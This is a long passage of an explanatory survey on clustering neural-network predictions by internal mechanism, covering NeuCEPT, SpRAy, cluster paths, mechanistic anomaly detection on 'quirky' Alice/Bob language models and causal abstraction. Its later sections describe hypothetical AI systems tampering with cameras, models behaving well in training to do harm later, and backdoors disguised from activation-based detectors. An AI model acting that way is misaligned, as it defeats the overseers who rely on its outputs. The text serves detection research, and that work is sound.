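Vu and colleagues set the limit at 40% for CheXNet, so the guarantee there is loose. The guarantee also assumes that the joint distribution of the activations is known, but they had to estimate it from images. Another weakness is that the blanket can be very large. If the output is a weighted sum of a layer's activations and none of the weights is zero, every neuron in that layer normally belongs to the blanket, so any selection would satisfy the guarantee.

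In the final step, NeuCEPT reduces the selected neurons to a few representatives and runs a standard clustering algorithm on their activations. One option is k-means, which places *K* centers among the data, assigns each prediction to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its predictions, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The researcher has to guess *K*, the number of mechanisms.

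### Reliable and unreliable pneumonia predictions

The CheXNet analysis is the closest these methods come to a reliability estimate for each group. Vu and colleagues report that 60.6% of the network's pneumonia predictions were correct overall, but 91.3% in one group of 180 and 36.7% in another of 150. They give 1,035 as the number of positive predictions. If all the figures refer to these same predictions, the remaining ones can be worked out by subtraction:

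| Group | Predictions | Correct | Precision | 95% sampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pneumonia predictions | 1,035 | 627 | 61% | 58–64% |
| Reliable group | 180 | 164 | 91% | 86–94% |
| Unreliable group | 150 | 55 | 37% | 29–45% |
| Everything else | 705 | 408 | 58% | 54–61% |

The count of 164 is approximate, because no whole number out of 180 gives exactly 91.3%.

A user who accepted only the reliable group would keep 17% of the predictions. Rejecting only the unreliable group would keep 86% but raise precision just four points, to about 65%. It would remove 95 of the 408 errors, along with 55 correct predictions. Most predictions fall into neither group, and their precision is close to the overall 61%. Using each group's own precision as the confidence for its predictions, instead of 61% for all of them, would reduce the expected squared error by about a tenth, from 0.239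 to 0.214.

Chance alone can't explain the differences. The precision of random sets of 180 predictions would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the reliable group is more than eight standard deviations above the average. Even picking the best of many clusterings would not produce a gap that large if the clusters were unrelated to correctness.

But the clusters might just reflect the confidence score. NeuCEPT selects neurons that carry information about the pneumonia score, so clustering by their activations may largely separate high scores from low ones. Vu and colleagues do not report comparing the groups with CheXNet's own probabilities, so the grouping may add nothing to them. They also do not report testing the groups on a second set of images. The neuron selection and the clustering did not use the diagnoses, which reduces the risk of overfitting. Still, the results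 could have influenced the choice of layers, the number of clusters and which groups to report.

Vu and colleagues report 2,978 X-rays in total and 1,035 patients with pneumonia, which is also the number of positive predictions. The match may be a coincidence, a result of how they set the threshold, or a copying error. If the figure is right, 34.8% of the patients had pneumonia. The unreliable group's precision of 36.7% is barely higher, so a positive prediction in that group gives a doctor almost no information about whether the patient has pneumonia.

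The 91% figure would also depend on that high rate of disease. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, precision would fall to about 19% for the reliable group and about 3% for all flags, even if the network worked as before.

### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters explanations of a model's predictions instead of its activations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to find "Clever Hans" behavior, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

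The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. If two neurons contributed 3 and 2 to a score of 5, they receive 3 and 2. Each then divides its share among the neurons that feed it, and so on down to the pixels, so that the pixel values add up to the original score. SpRAy then proceeds as follows:

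1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest and shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size.
2. Build a network of heatmaps in which stronger links connect more similar ones.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which looks for sets of heatmaps with strong links inside the set and weak links to the rest. It does this by calculating the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the heatmaps formed three completely separate sets, exactly three eigenvalues would be zero.
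4. Look for a jump between successive eigenvalues, which suggests how many well-separated clusters there are, and show those clusters to a person.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep neural networks. Its "horse" heatmaps fell into four clusters. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a source tag in the other two. The tag is a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures.

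They then checked that the tag mattered. Cutting it out of horse pictures greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score but had almost no effect on the score from a neural network trained on the same data. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also uncovered a shortcut in the neural network, which recognized airplanes partly from the padding that developers had added to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

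This is good evidence that SpRAy can separate predictions made for different reasons, but the resulting clusters may not differ in precision. The tag was distinctive of horse pictures throughout the dataset, so "horse" predictions based on it were probably right most of the time on the test images. A user who estimated each cluster's reliability by counting correct predictions could have rated the tag clusters highly, and that estimate would have failed on photographs from any other source. A person looking at the clusters has to notice the problem, using the knowledge that text in a corner is not a horse.

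*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) extends the idea from finding strategies to checking single predictions. Its method, prototypical concept-based explanations, describes each prediction by how much learned concepts contributed to it, and summarizes each class by a few prototypes, or typical combinations of concepts. A prediction close to a prototype follows a familiar strategy, and one far from all of them is worth checking. But a familiar strategy can be unsound. A fifth of horse pictures carry the source tag, so relying on the tag could well be a prototype, and a prediction that matched it would look normal.

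### Precision by cluster in animal X-rays

In *A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions*, Tersol Montserrat, Loftus and Daihes (2023) measured precision in each cluster. They worked with a commercial system for detecting limb fractures in animal X-rays, and used 3,970 images, a fifth of them for testing. They call a prediction aberrant if the features behind it differ greatly from those that define the class, so a prediction can be aberrant even if the animal has a fracture.

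For each image, they made a heatmap, cropped the X-ray to the highlighted region, and passed the crop and the heatmap to a second network, which turned them into a vector. They then grouped similar vectors into six clusters. They chose the number partly with standard measures of cluster quality and partly by looking at the images. Expert radiologists then reviewed crops that did not match where veterinarians had marked the fracture.

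| Cluster | Crops that fell into it | Aberrant predictions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Screws | None reported | 100% |
| 1 | Mostly no lines | 25% | 91.5% or 0% |
| 2 | Vertical lines | Under 5% | 91.8% |
| 3 | Metal plates | Under 1% | 100% |
| 4 | Zoomed-out views | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | Horizontal and most oblique lines | Under 5% | 95.6% |

The original system had a precision of 76.8%, so the differences are large. But the results for cluster 1 are inconsistent. The text gives a precision of 91.5%, while according to a figure caption, clusters 1 and 4 had no correct predictions. Tersol Montserrat and colleagues repeat the zero in their conference poster, but they also report that excluding the aberrant predictions reduced recall, the share of fractures found, by 7.2%. Removing clusters that contain no correct predictions can't reduce recall, so at least one of these figures is wrong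 or refers to something else.

The paper doesn't give the number of predictions in each cluster, so the perfect scores are hard to interpret. If a cluster held 20 predictions and all were correct, its true precision could still be as low as 86%. The model may also be using a shortcut in the best clusters. Surgeons use plates and screws to hold broken bones together, so an X-ray that shows them very likely shows a fracture too. If such images make up much of clusters 0 and 3, the perfect precision is partly due to the model recognizing the hardware, which a veterinarian can see anyway.

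The study provides weaker evidence about mechanisms than SpRAy does. The vectors come from a separate network trained with labels to recognize aberrant predictions, so the clusters describe how that second network represents the highlighted region. The method is close to training an error detector. Tersol Montserrat and colleagues do not compare it with the classifier's confidence, and they note that someone has to redo the clustering by hand whenever the classifier is retrained.

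### Following a prediction through several layers

NeuCEPT clusters the selected activations together. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) instead run k-means separately on the activations at each of several layers and describe each input by the sequence of clusters it falls into. An image in cluster 2 at one layer, cluster 5 at the next and cluster 1 at the last has the path 2→5→1. They assume that images with the same path are processed through the same intermediate concepts.

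To see whether paths reveal a known shortcut, they trained a small network to tell cats from dogs after adding a colored patch to the pictures. In 90% of cases, cats had a red patch and dogs a blue one. The network was right on 96.5% of test images with these patches but on only 54% when the colors were random. Three paths covered almost all of the 10,000 images they clustered:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch color |
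|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

If the network answers "dog" on the first path and "cat" on the second, about 99% of its answers there are correct, while on the third path any single answer would be right only about half the time. The paths therefore separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, as a user would want. But the total of almost 5,000 images per class matches the training set, so these figures may be too optimistic. And when the colors were random, the average share of a path's images that belonged to its most common class fell from 0.96 to 0.54, because the network was still using the patch even though it no longer predicted the animal.

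Paths also leave out part of the computation, since images on the same path sometimes get different answers. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a second model to predict a network's hair-color answers on celebrity photographs from the path alone. It agreed with the network 81% of the time with five clusters in the final layer and about 90% with 15, and adding more clusters did not improve agreement.

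More clusters make paths more informative but also rarer. In a large vision transformer, grouping the activity of four layers into 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters allowed 800,000 paths, of which 28,712 occurred. The 1,000 most common covered only 47% of the images. Estimating precision to within 5 percentage points would take 138 labeled cases per path, or about 4 million for all the paths that occurred, so a user would have to either estimate reliability only for the common paths or merge the others.

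Kroeger and Bindschaedler also used rare paths to detect out-of-distribution images. This version does not use the k-means paths. It reduces each layer's activations to six statistics, such as their maximum, mean and variance, and clusters those with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. A layer is marked as abnormal if its statistics are unlikely for their cluster, and the detector flags the image if its whole path is rare in the training data. They compared its AUC-ROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones with those of three other detectors:

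| Familiar images | Largest softmax probability | ODIN | Nearest neighbors | Cluster paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| House numbers | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

ODIN is an improved version of the softmax score, and the nearest-neighbor method compares each layer's activations with those of training images. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, cluster paths also accepted 6% to 7% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 21% to 72% for the softmax probability.

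These results are strong, but the test was fairly favorable. Two of the seven collections of unfamiliar images were pure noise, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using another of the seven, a collection of random photographs. More importantly, the detector was tested on recognizing unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers, and the two can differ widely, as they did for the brightened photographs.

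### Whether a cluster is a mechanism

All of these methods rely on the inference that similar patterns reflect a shared mechanism, which can fail in several ways. For one, the clusters may only reflect what the images look like. In Inception-v3, NeuCEPT separated pictures of a single bee from pictures dominated by flowers, much as it had separated single goldfish from shoals. Vu and colleagues take the visible difference as evidence that the network processes the two kinds differently. But different-looking pictures almost always produce different activations, even if the network reaches the answer in the same way. Choosing neurons that carry information about the output makes it less likely that the clusters reflect only appearance, but does not rule it out, and Vu and colleagues did not examine how the clusters relate to visual concepts.

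SpRAy split the source-tag mechanism into separate clusters for portrait and landscape pictures, presumably because the tag sits in a different place once the heatmaps have the same shape. For a user, both clusters have the same problem. SpRAy can also merge two mechanisms into one cluster, because two features can occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a background texture and a color cast over the whole image are hard to tell apart in heatmaps. They suggest applying SpRAy to relevance scores from a deeper layer, where different neurons are more likely to represent the two.

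Cluster paths can also change when the answer does not. Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted celebrity photographs by up to 5% of their width and height. About a fifth of the cluster assignments changed, while accuracy was still 91% of its level on the unshifted photographs. They interpret such changes as an early warning that the network is becoming unstable. It is at least as plausible that k-means draws boundaries where the network has none, so a small, harmless change in activations moves an image into the next cluster.

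The boundaries between groups depend on the number of clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used three clusters for the final layer of the cat-and-dog network because trials with different numbers kept revealing a third region. With only two, the 847 ambiguous images would have had to join another path. If they had joined the red-patch path, which matches theirs at the other three layers, that path would have been 91% cats, and the group in which the network was guessing would have disappeared. SpRAy's eigenvalues help somewhat in choosing the number, but according to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), the original study identified the cluster structure from them by hand. That paper extends SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the coordinates from spectral clustering in two dimensions, but a person must still judge what counts as a cluster.

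A pattern may also have no effect on the output. Vu and colleagues tested this for neurons in two smaller networks by adding noise to a layer while protecting the neurons that NeuCEPT had selected. In most of the tests, accuracy stayed higher than when they protected neurons chosen by standard explanation methods. This shows that the selected neurons affect accuracy, but it doesn't show that the differences between clusters affect the output. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their paths as correlational. The experiments with the source tag and the padding are more convincing because changing the feature that defined a cluster also changed the output.

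Even when clusters match mechanisms, the algorithm may miss the rare ones. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy as a way to label groups of images for methods that correct shortcuts. They used small datasets in which nearly all images followed the shortcut, to imitate conditions in medicine. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal in size, but they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labeling by hand. The small groups in their datasets are the images on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Merging these into a larger group hides the errors a user most needs to find, and even if the clustering separates them, there may be too few labeled cases to measure their precision.

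## Experiments in which the mechanism was planted

Experimenters can more easily check whether groups match mechanisms when they have trained the mechanisms into the model themselves. They know which predictions each mechanism should account for, so they can score a method by how closely its groups match the expected ones.

### Teaching digits before odd and even

Vu and colleagues call their version prior-knowledge training. They train a network on a detailed task, copy its weights into a second network, and train that one on a task with coarser labels. In one experiment, the first task was to identify the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the second was to say whether a digit is even or odd. In the other, the first task was to sort the photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and the second was to tell animals from objects. They expected the second network to keep using what the first had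 learned, and so to have at least one mechanism per original class: five each for even and odd digits, six for animals and four for objects.

To score a clustering, they use cluster entropy, the average uncertainty about the original class that remains once the cluster is known. If *c* is a cluster and *y* an original class, it equals

Σ *p*(*y*, *c*) log₂(1/*p*(*y*|*c*)),

summed over all clusters and classes. Suppose a network labels eight images "even", four of them 0s and four of them 2s. Before any clustering, the digit is a coin flip, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If one cluster holds three 0s and one 2, and the other holds one 0 and three 2s, each has an entropy of 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25), or 0.81 bits. Perfect clusters would score 0. With five equally common digits, the scale runs from 0 to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

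On MNIST, the clusters that NeuCEPT found among even digits followed the original digits, and the entropy was lowest at five clusters, the expected number. That minimum is weaker evidence than it looks, because splitting a cluster can never raise the entropy, and giving every image its own cluster brings it to zero. The entropy therefore tends to fall as clusters are added, whatever the network has learned. Agglomerative clustering, one of the algorithms NeuCEPT used, builds large clusters by merging small ones, so for a fixed set of neurons and images, its entropy can stop falling at five clusters but can't rise as more are added.

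Comparing networks at the same number of clusters avoids this problem. Vu and colleagues also trained networks on the coarse task alone and subtracted the planted network's entropy from theirs. With neurons that NeuCEPT selected, the difference consistently showed that only the planted network's clusters followed the original classes. With neurons selected by four standard methods that score each neuron's contribution to the output, the difference was close to zero at some layers.

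The CIFAR-10 results showed no clear preference for the expected number of clusters. Vu and colleagues suggest that the larger network may have many more mechanisms than original classes. That is possible, but it makes the test hard to fail, because a minimum at the expected number counts as success and a missing one counts as a sign of extra mechanisms. Another possible reason is that they allowed more irrelevant neurons into the selection, requiring at least 90% of the selected neurons to be critical on MNIST but only 40% to 80% on CIFAR-10.

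The planting also may not have worked as intended. For CIFAR-10, they froze about 40% of the weights before the second round of training to preserve what the network had learned earlier, but for MNIST they let every weight change. The entropy results show that the MNIST network still represented digits separately, but it could have been using other features to decide between even and odd. They also did not compare precision between clusters. The MNIST networks were at least 98% accurate, so there were few errors for any grouping to isolate.

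### Flagging outputs that the usual explanation doesn't cover

Mechanistic anomaly detection tests only whether the explanation for a model's trusted outputs also covers a new output, so it doesn't require finding every mechanism. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, proposed it in 2022.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But if a thief is going to replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras, an accurate model will predict the same picture. The method is meant to separate these cases as follows:

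1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and the inputs, of why the model predicts a picture of the diamond in these situations.
3. When the model predicts the same picture for a new input, test whether that explanation still applies. If not, treat the prediction as suspect.

A real explanation would combine many reasons, and it might include tampering if some had slipped into the trusted data. ARC therefore suggests choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of bad reasons in those data. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could be the complete set of good ones, and a new prediction passes only if every such set explains it. In this invented example, ε is 0.1%:

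| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | New prediction made for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | Passes |
| The lock stops a thief | 4.92% | Passes |
| A thief tampered with the cameras | 0.05% | Flagged |
| A guard dog stops a thief | 0.03% | Flagged |

The other three reasons explain 99.95% of the trusted cases, above the required 99.9%, so tampering might not be a good reason. But the same argument applies to the guard dog. The rule depends on how common a reason was in the trusted data, not on how often predictions made for that reason are correct.

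ARC considers such false alarms manageable but worries more about reasons that never occurred in the trusted data. If that data contains no attempted thefts, a clever new defense would look as abnormal as tampering. Adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. If the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate agree because it is safe, whether a lock or a new defense protected it. If a thief has faked both readings, they agree for a different reason. ARC had not worked this out in detail, partly because it still lacked an adequate definition of "explanation".

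### Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

Even with a good definition, there might be no practical way to compute which mechanism produced an output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test, a quick check for prime numbers, to illustrate this difficulty. A number *n* passes the test if, for a randomly chosen smaller number *a*, dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*.

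Every prime passes for every choice of *a*, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. A number *n* with no repeated prime factor always passes if *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself, while 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

There are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers below one million, so a randomly picked number that passes for every *a* is prime more than 99.9% of the time. But a search for a passing number with an extra property that is rare among primes and common among composites may well return a Carmichael number. ARC fears the same effect when an AI system searches for actions that a model predicts will look good, because tampering may be easier to find than success.

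Stronger tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but people managed without them until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive one automatically from the Fermat test. Similarly, a network could learn a computation that two different causes can trigger, with no one able to tell the causes apart. ARC hopes to prove that this can't happen when the mechanisms are sufficiently distinct. It guesses a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It knew of no clear counterexample, but it regards this as weak evidence because the claim is so sweeping and "distinct mechanisms" has no precise meaning yet.

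If the claim is false, then in the cases where it fails, a user could not sort the model's predictions efficiently, however well they understood its internal state. That matters a great deal to ARC, which wants methods that work in the worst case, but less to a hospital that needs a method to work on one X-ray network. The hospital could learn little about its network from a contrived counterexample.

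### A former researcher's doubts

David Matolcsi, who worked on this research program at ARC, explains in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* why he is pessimistic about it. He imagines a thief who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots and an AI system that defends it with another swarm. The diamond stays in place, and the cameras show it correctly. He doubts that any boundary would classify tampering as abnormal and this defense as normal.

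According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agree that outlandish cases would cause false alarms but expect them to be less common than he does. He thinks a slightly different drill might be enough to cause one. He says the disagreement is hard to make precise because nobody has an algorithm, or even a rough idea of one, whose false alarms could be counted. The lack of an algorithm seems to be his most serious objection. His others are about how a method would behave, and someone with a working method could answer them.

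He also describes a later version of ARC's remedy, which removes parts of a plan and checks whether the predicted pictures contradict each other. If a dishonest system fakes only half of the cameras, they will disagree, whereas an honest system that carries out only half of its plan to protect the diamond may let the thief succeed, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi likes the idea but doubts that it would work when the system hires people to do the tampering, because half of that plan may simply fail. It would also raise false alarms when a thief attacks the cameras and an honest system defends them, since half a defense leaves some cameras faked and others not. He reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution for it.

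It is also unclear how broadly to define a reason, which is the same reference class problem that arises with patients. ARC hopes to catch a model that behaves well in training only to gain an opportunity to do harm later. It argues that the model's answers in training vary with its beliefs about the world, whereas its harmful answers vary with its strategy. Matolcsi replies that both could have the same reason, which is that they serve the model's long-term goals. With a narrow definition, ARC might catch the change in behavior but would get more false alarms from harmless novelty.

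Matolcsi is no more hopeful about a simpler case that ARC often studies, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. A fast model normally gives the same answer, and the method has to detect when it won't, without running the slow model. This makes it clear what counts as an anomaly, but he can't see how to match the two models' computations. For example, a good chess program and an exhaustive search through all possible games often choose the same move, but he doubts that parts of one correspond to parts of the other.

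### Language models that answer for Alice and Bob

Researchers have tested simpler detectors on planted mechanisms. Mallen and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models to answer yes-or-no questions as accurately as possible if the prompt names Alice, but to follow a fixed, sometimes wrong rule if it names Bob. A detector is trained only on Alice's easy questions, then tested on distinguishing Bob's answers from Alice's on hard questions. EleutherAI reports an average AUC-ROC of 0.95 for the original experiments, which is the chance that the detector scores a random Bob answer as more anomalous than a random Alice answer.

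But a detector could do well just by noticing that the name was not Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detector's training data contained only four of the Alice-like names, and the test used 12 others of each kind, so every name in the test was new. When they ran one detector on both the old and new versions, its scores on the new version were higher for only one set of questions and considerably lower for many of the others.

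They used two models of moderate size, Mistral 7B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and question sets that ranged from arithmetic to city populations and the sentiment of reviews. Their detectors combined a set of internal features with a rule for scoring how unusual they are. The main features were:

- **Activations**, taken from one layer or several.
- **Attributions**, which estimate how far the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head (a component that moves information between words) produced its average output instead of its actual one.
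- **Probe shifts**, which estimate how much such changes would reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's answer.
- **Sparse features**, produced by a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active elements from a long list.

One scoring rule was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average trusted point, relative to how much the trusted points vary in that direction. If one neuron has a standard deviation of 1 on trusted questions and another has 10, a deviation of 5 counts as 5 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second. The full formula also accounts for correlations between neurons. Another rule, the local outlier factor, checks whether a point has fewer close neighbors than its neighbors do.

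These rules are "online", so they can score the first suspicious answer as it arrives. "Offline" rules also use the whole batch of unlabeled test answers. The most successful offline rule, quantum entropy, looks for a direction in which the test answers vary much more than the trusted ones.

| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral, average AUC-ROC | Llama, average AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
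| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shifts | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse features | Number never active on trusted data | Not reported | 0.737 |

Two simpler signals did worse on Mistral. A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements scored 0.642. The other signal was a measure of confidence, based on how far the model's answer shifted after a suggestion in the prompt that the answer might be no. It scored 0.506, about chance. At least on this crude measure, the model was about as confident when it followed Bob's rule as when it answered for Alice.

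### Where detection failed

The averages combine near-perfect results with near-random ones. In this table, the online figures are for the local outlier factor and the offline ones for quantum entropy, both applied to activations:

| Questions about | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
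| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0.583* | 0.622* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.814 | 0.558* | 0.571* |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.572* | 0.386* |

The asterisks mark question sets on which Llama may never have learned Bob's rule. Johnston and colleagues give two different lists of these sets. They also write that they excluded them, but their averages match the tables only if the sets are included. A detector can't find a mechanism that the model doesn't have, so the averages for Llama are partly unfair to the detectors. Five of the sets that both models learned have local outlier factor scores for both (addition, subtraction, multiplication, populations and sentiment). On these, the average is 0.93 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama, so there is still a gap when both models have learned the rule, though it comes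 mostly from populations and sentiment.

Some of the science results have another cause, which is an imbalance in the answers. More than 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Alice's answers to the hard questions were therefore unlike anything in the trusted data, and the detector with an AUC-ROC of 0.386 usually ranked them as more anomalous than Bob's. This is a small-scale example of the false alarms that Matolcsi predicted. Such an imbalance doesn't always cause them, though. The population questions had a similar one, and detectors still found Bob's answers in Mistral almost perfectly. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions at a middle layer, Bob's answers differed from Alice's mainly in one direction, and hard questions differed from easy ones mainly in another.

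The successes may also be less impressive than they look. On modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, the local outlier factor reached 0.999 even though Mistral hardly learned to answer differently for Bob. The detector was therefore probably responding to the kind of name in the prompt, and it may have done the same on other questions. For populations, EleutherAI could separate Alice's prompts from Bob's using attributions from the first layer, before the model could have done much work on the question. EleutherAI suggests that the change at that layer may only remove the "Bob" label.

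A model could also compute both answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end, as EleutherAI suggests. EleutherAI found one connection between the last two layers that appeared to have a large effect on the switch between Alice's and Bob's behavior on several sets of questions. If the choice comes that late, most of the computation may be the same for both characters, and earlier layers may contain little for a detector to use except the name.

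Trying more detectors did not help much, because most of them made the same distinctions. Across question sets and layers, Mahalanobis distance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with local outlier factor scores and 0.99 with the count of new sparse features, but only 0.60 with the scores of an attribution-based detector. Attributions sometimes worked slightly where activations failed. The clearest case was on questions about whether one sentence implies another, where an attribution-based detector scored 0.957 on Mistral. But simply combining the two kinds of feature did not raise the average.

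### Detecting Bob's rule and detecting errors

Bob's rule often gives the same answer as Alice's. Johnston and colleagues calculated separate figures for questions on which the two agree and on which they disagree. For quantum entropy on Mistral, the AUC-ROC was 0.926 where they agree and 0.964 where they disagree. On Llama, the figures were 0.806 and 0.766. The detectors flagged Bob's answers about as readily when they matched Alice's as when they differed. This is a good result for mechanism detection, because when the answers match, the output alone can't show which rule was used. But a user looking for wrong answers would get many false alarms.

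Suppose a model answers 500 questions as Alice with 95% precision and 500 as Bob with 60%, and a detector identifies Bob's answers perfectly.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's answers, accepted | 475 | 25 |
| Bob's answers, flagged | 300 | 200 |

The detector has an AUC-ROC of 1 for finding Bob but only 0.75 for finding errors. Withholding everything it flags would remove 200 of the 225 errors, along with 300 of the 775 correct answers.

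The grouping still helps in this example, because stating 95% and 60% instead of the overall 77.5% lowers the expected squared error from 0.174 to 0.144. But the user needs labeled answers from the flagged group to find out that its precision is 60%, and mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't supply them. It also can't rank Bob's answers against each other. That would require other information, such as whether his rule suits the question.

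### How far planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

ARC had recommended starting with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. For example, an attacker might train an image classifier to label every picture with a small yellow square as a dog. A backdoor gives a model two clearly different mechanisms, as Bob's rule does, and it is easy to check whether a method separates them. But a backdoor usually produces wrong answers, unlike Bob's rule, so a method that detects the backdoor also detects errors. Good results on backdoors may therefore overstate how well a method finds errors when an unusual mechanism is often right.

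Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, reported strong results with a method that measures how far a set of trusted examples can account for a model's output, and flags the output if they can't. On BackdoorBench, a standard collection of attacks on image classifiers, it had an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93 over seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. As usually defined, this rating rises when a defense blocks the attack and falls when it reduces accuracy, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Keenan and colleagues also found a significant improvement on language models, including some that attackers had trained to disguise the backdoor in their activations. Detectors that use only activations, including most of those tested on the quirky models, are vulnerable to this disguise.

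Planted mechanisms are probably easier to separate than natural ones. The quirky models had one alternative rule, which a name switched on completely, and they learned it from many labeled examples. EleutherAI notes that offline detection may have benefited because hundreds of anomalies of the same kind stand out together. If each anomaly were of a different kind, analyzing them in a batch might not help. Johnston and colleagues warn that performance could drop to chance on real tasks, and recommend tests that resemble the intended use.

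In one small experiment, EleutherAI tested its detectors on anomalies that nobody had trained into the model. These were adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUC-ROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier. In a classifier trained to resist such images, it did no better than chance, and a detector based on attributions did only marginally better.

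ARC also listed distinctions that arise without planting. When a language model writes a story, a character may give a wrong answer because the model doesn't know the right one, or because it has inferred that the character wouldn't know. A model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may answer yes because it believes the first or because it believes the second. If it believes both, either belief would have been enough, so the answer has no single correct group.

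## Dividing inputs by whether a causal explanation holds

ARC lacked an adequate definition of "explanation". Causal abstraction gives a precise one for explanations that take the form of a simple algorithm. Researchers match the algorithm's steps to parts of the network, change those parts, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the algorithm's predictions hold for some inputs but not others, researchers can group the inputs accordingly.

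### Testing an explanation by swapping internal states

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory. It represents an algorithm as a causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An alignment assigns each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the matching change in its assigned part.

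The usual way to make such a change is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's internal state from a "source" input to a "base" input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The proposed explanation is that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum in one place. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, copying the contents of that place should change the answer from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and any other answer counts against the explanation.

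Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network small enough to work through by hand. It decides whether two statements, *P* and *Q*, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes two hidden numbers:

*h₁* = 0.94*P* − 0.34*Q*

*h₂* = 0.34*P* + 0.94*Q*

It answers "true" if their sum is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs:

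| *P* | *Q* | *h₁* | *h₂* | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
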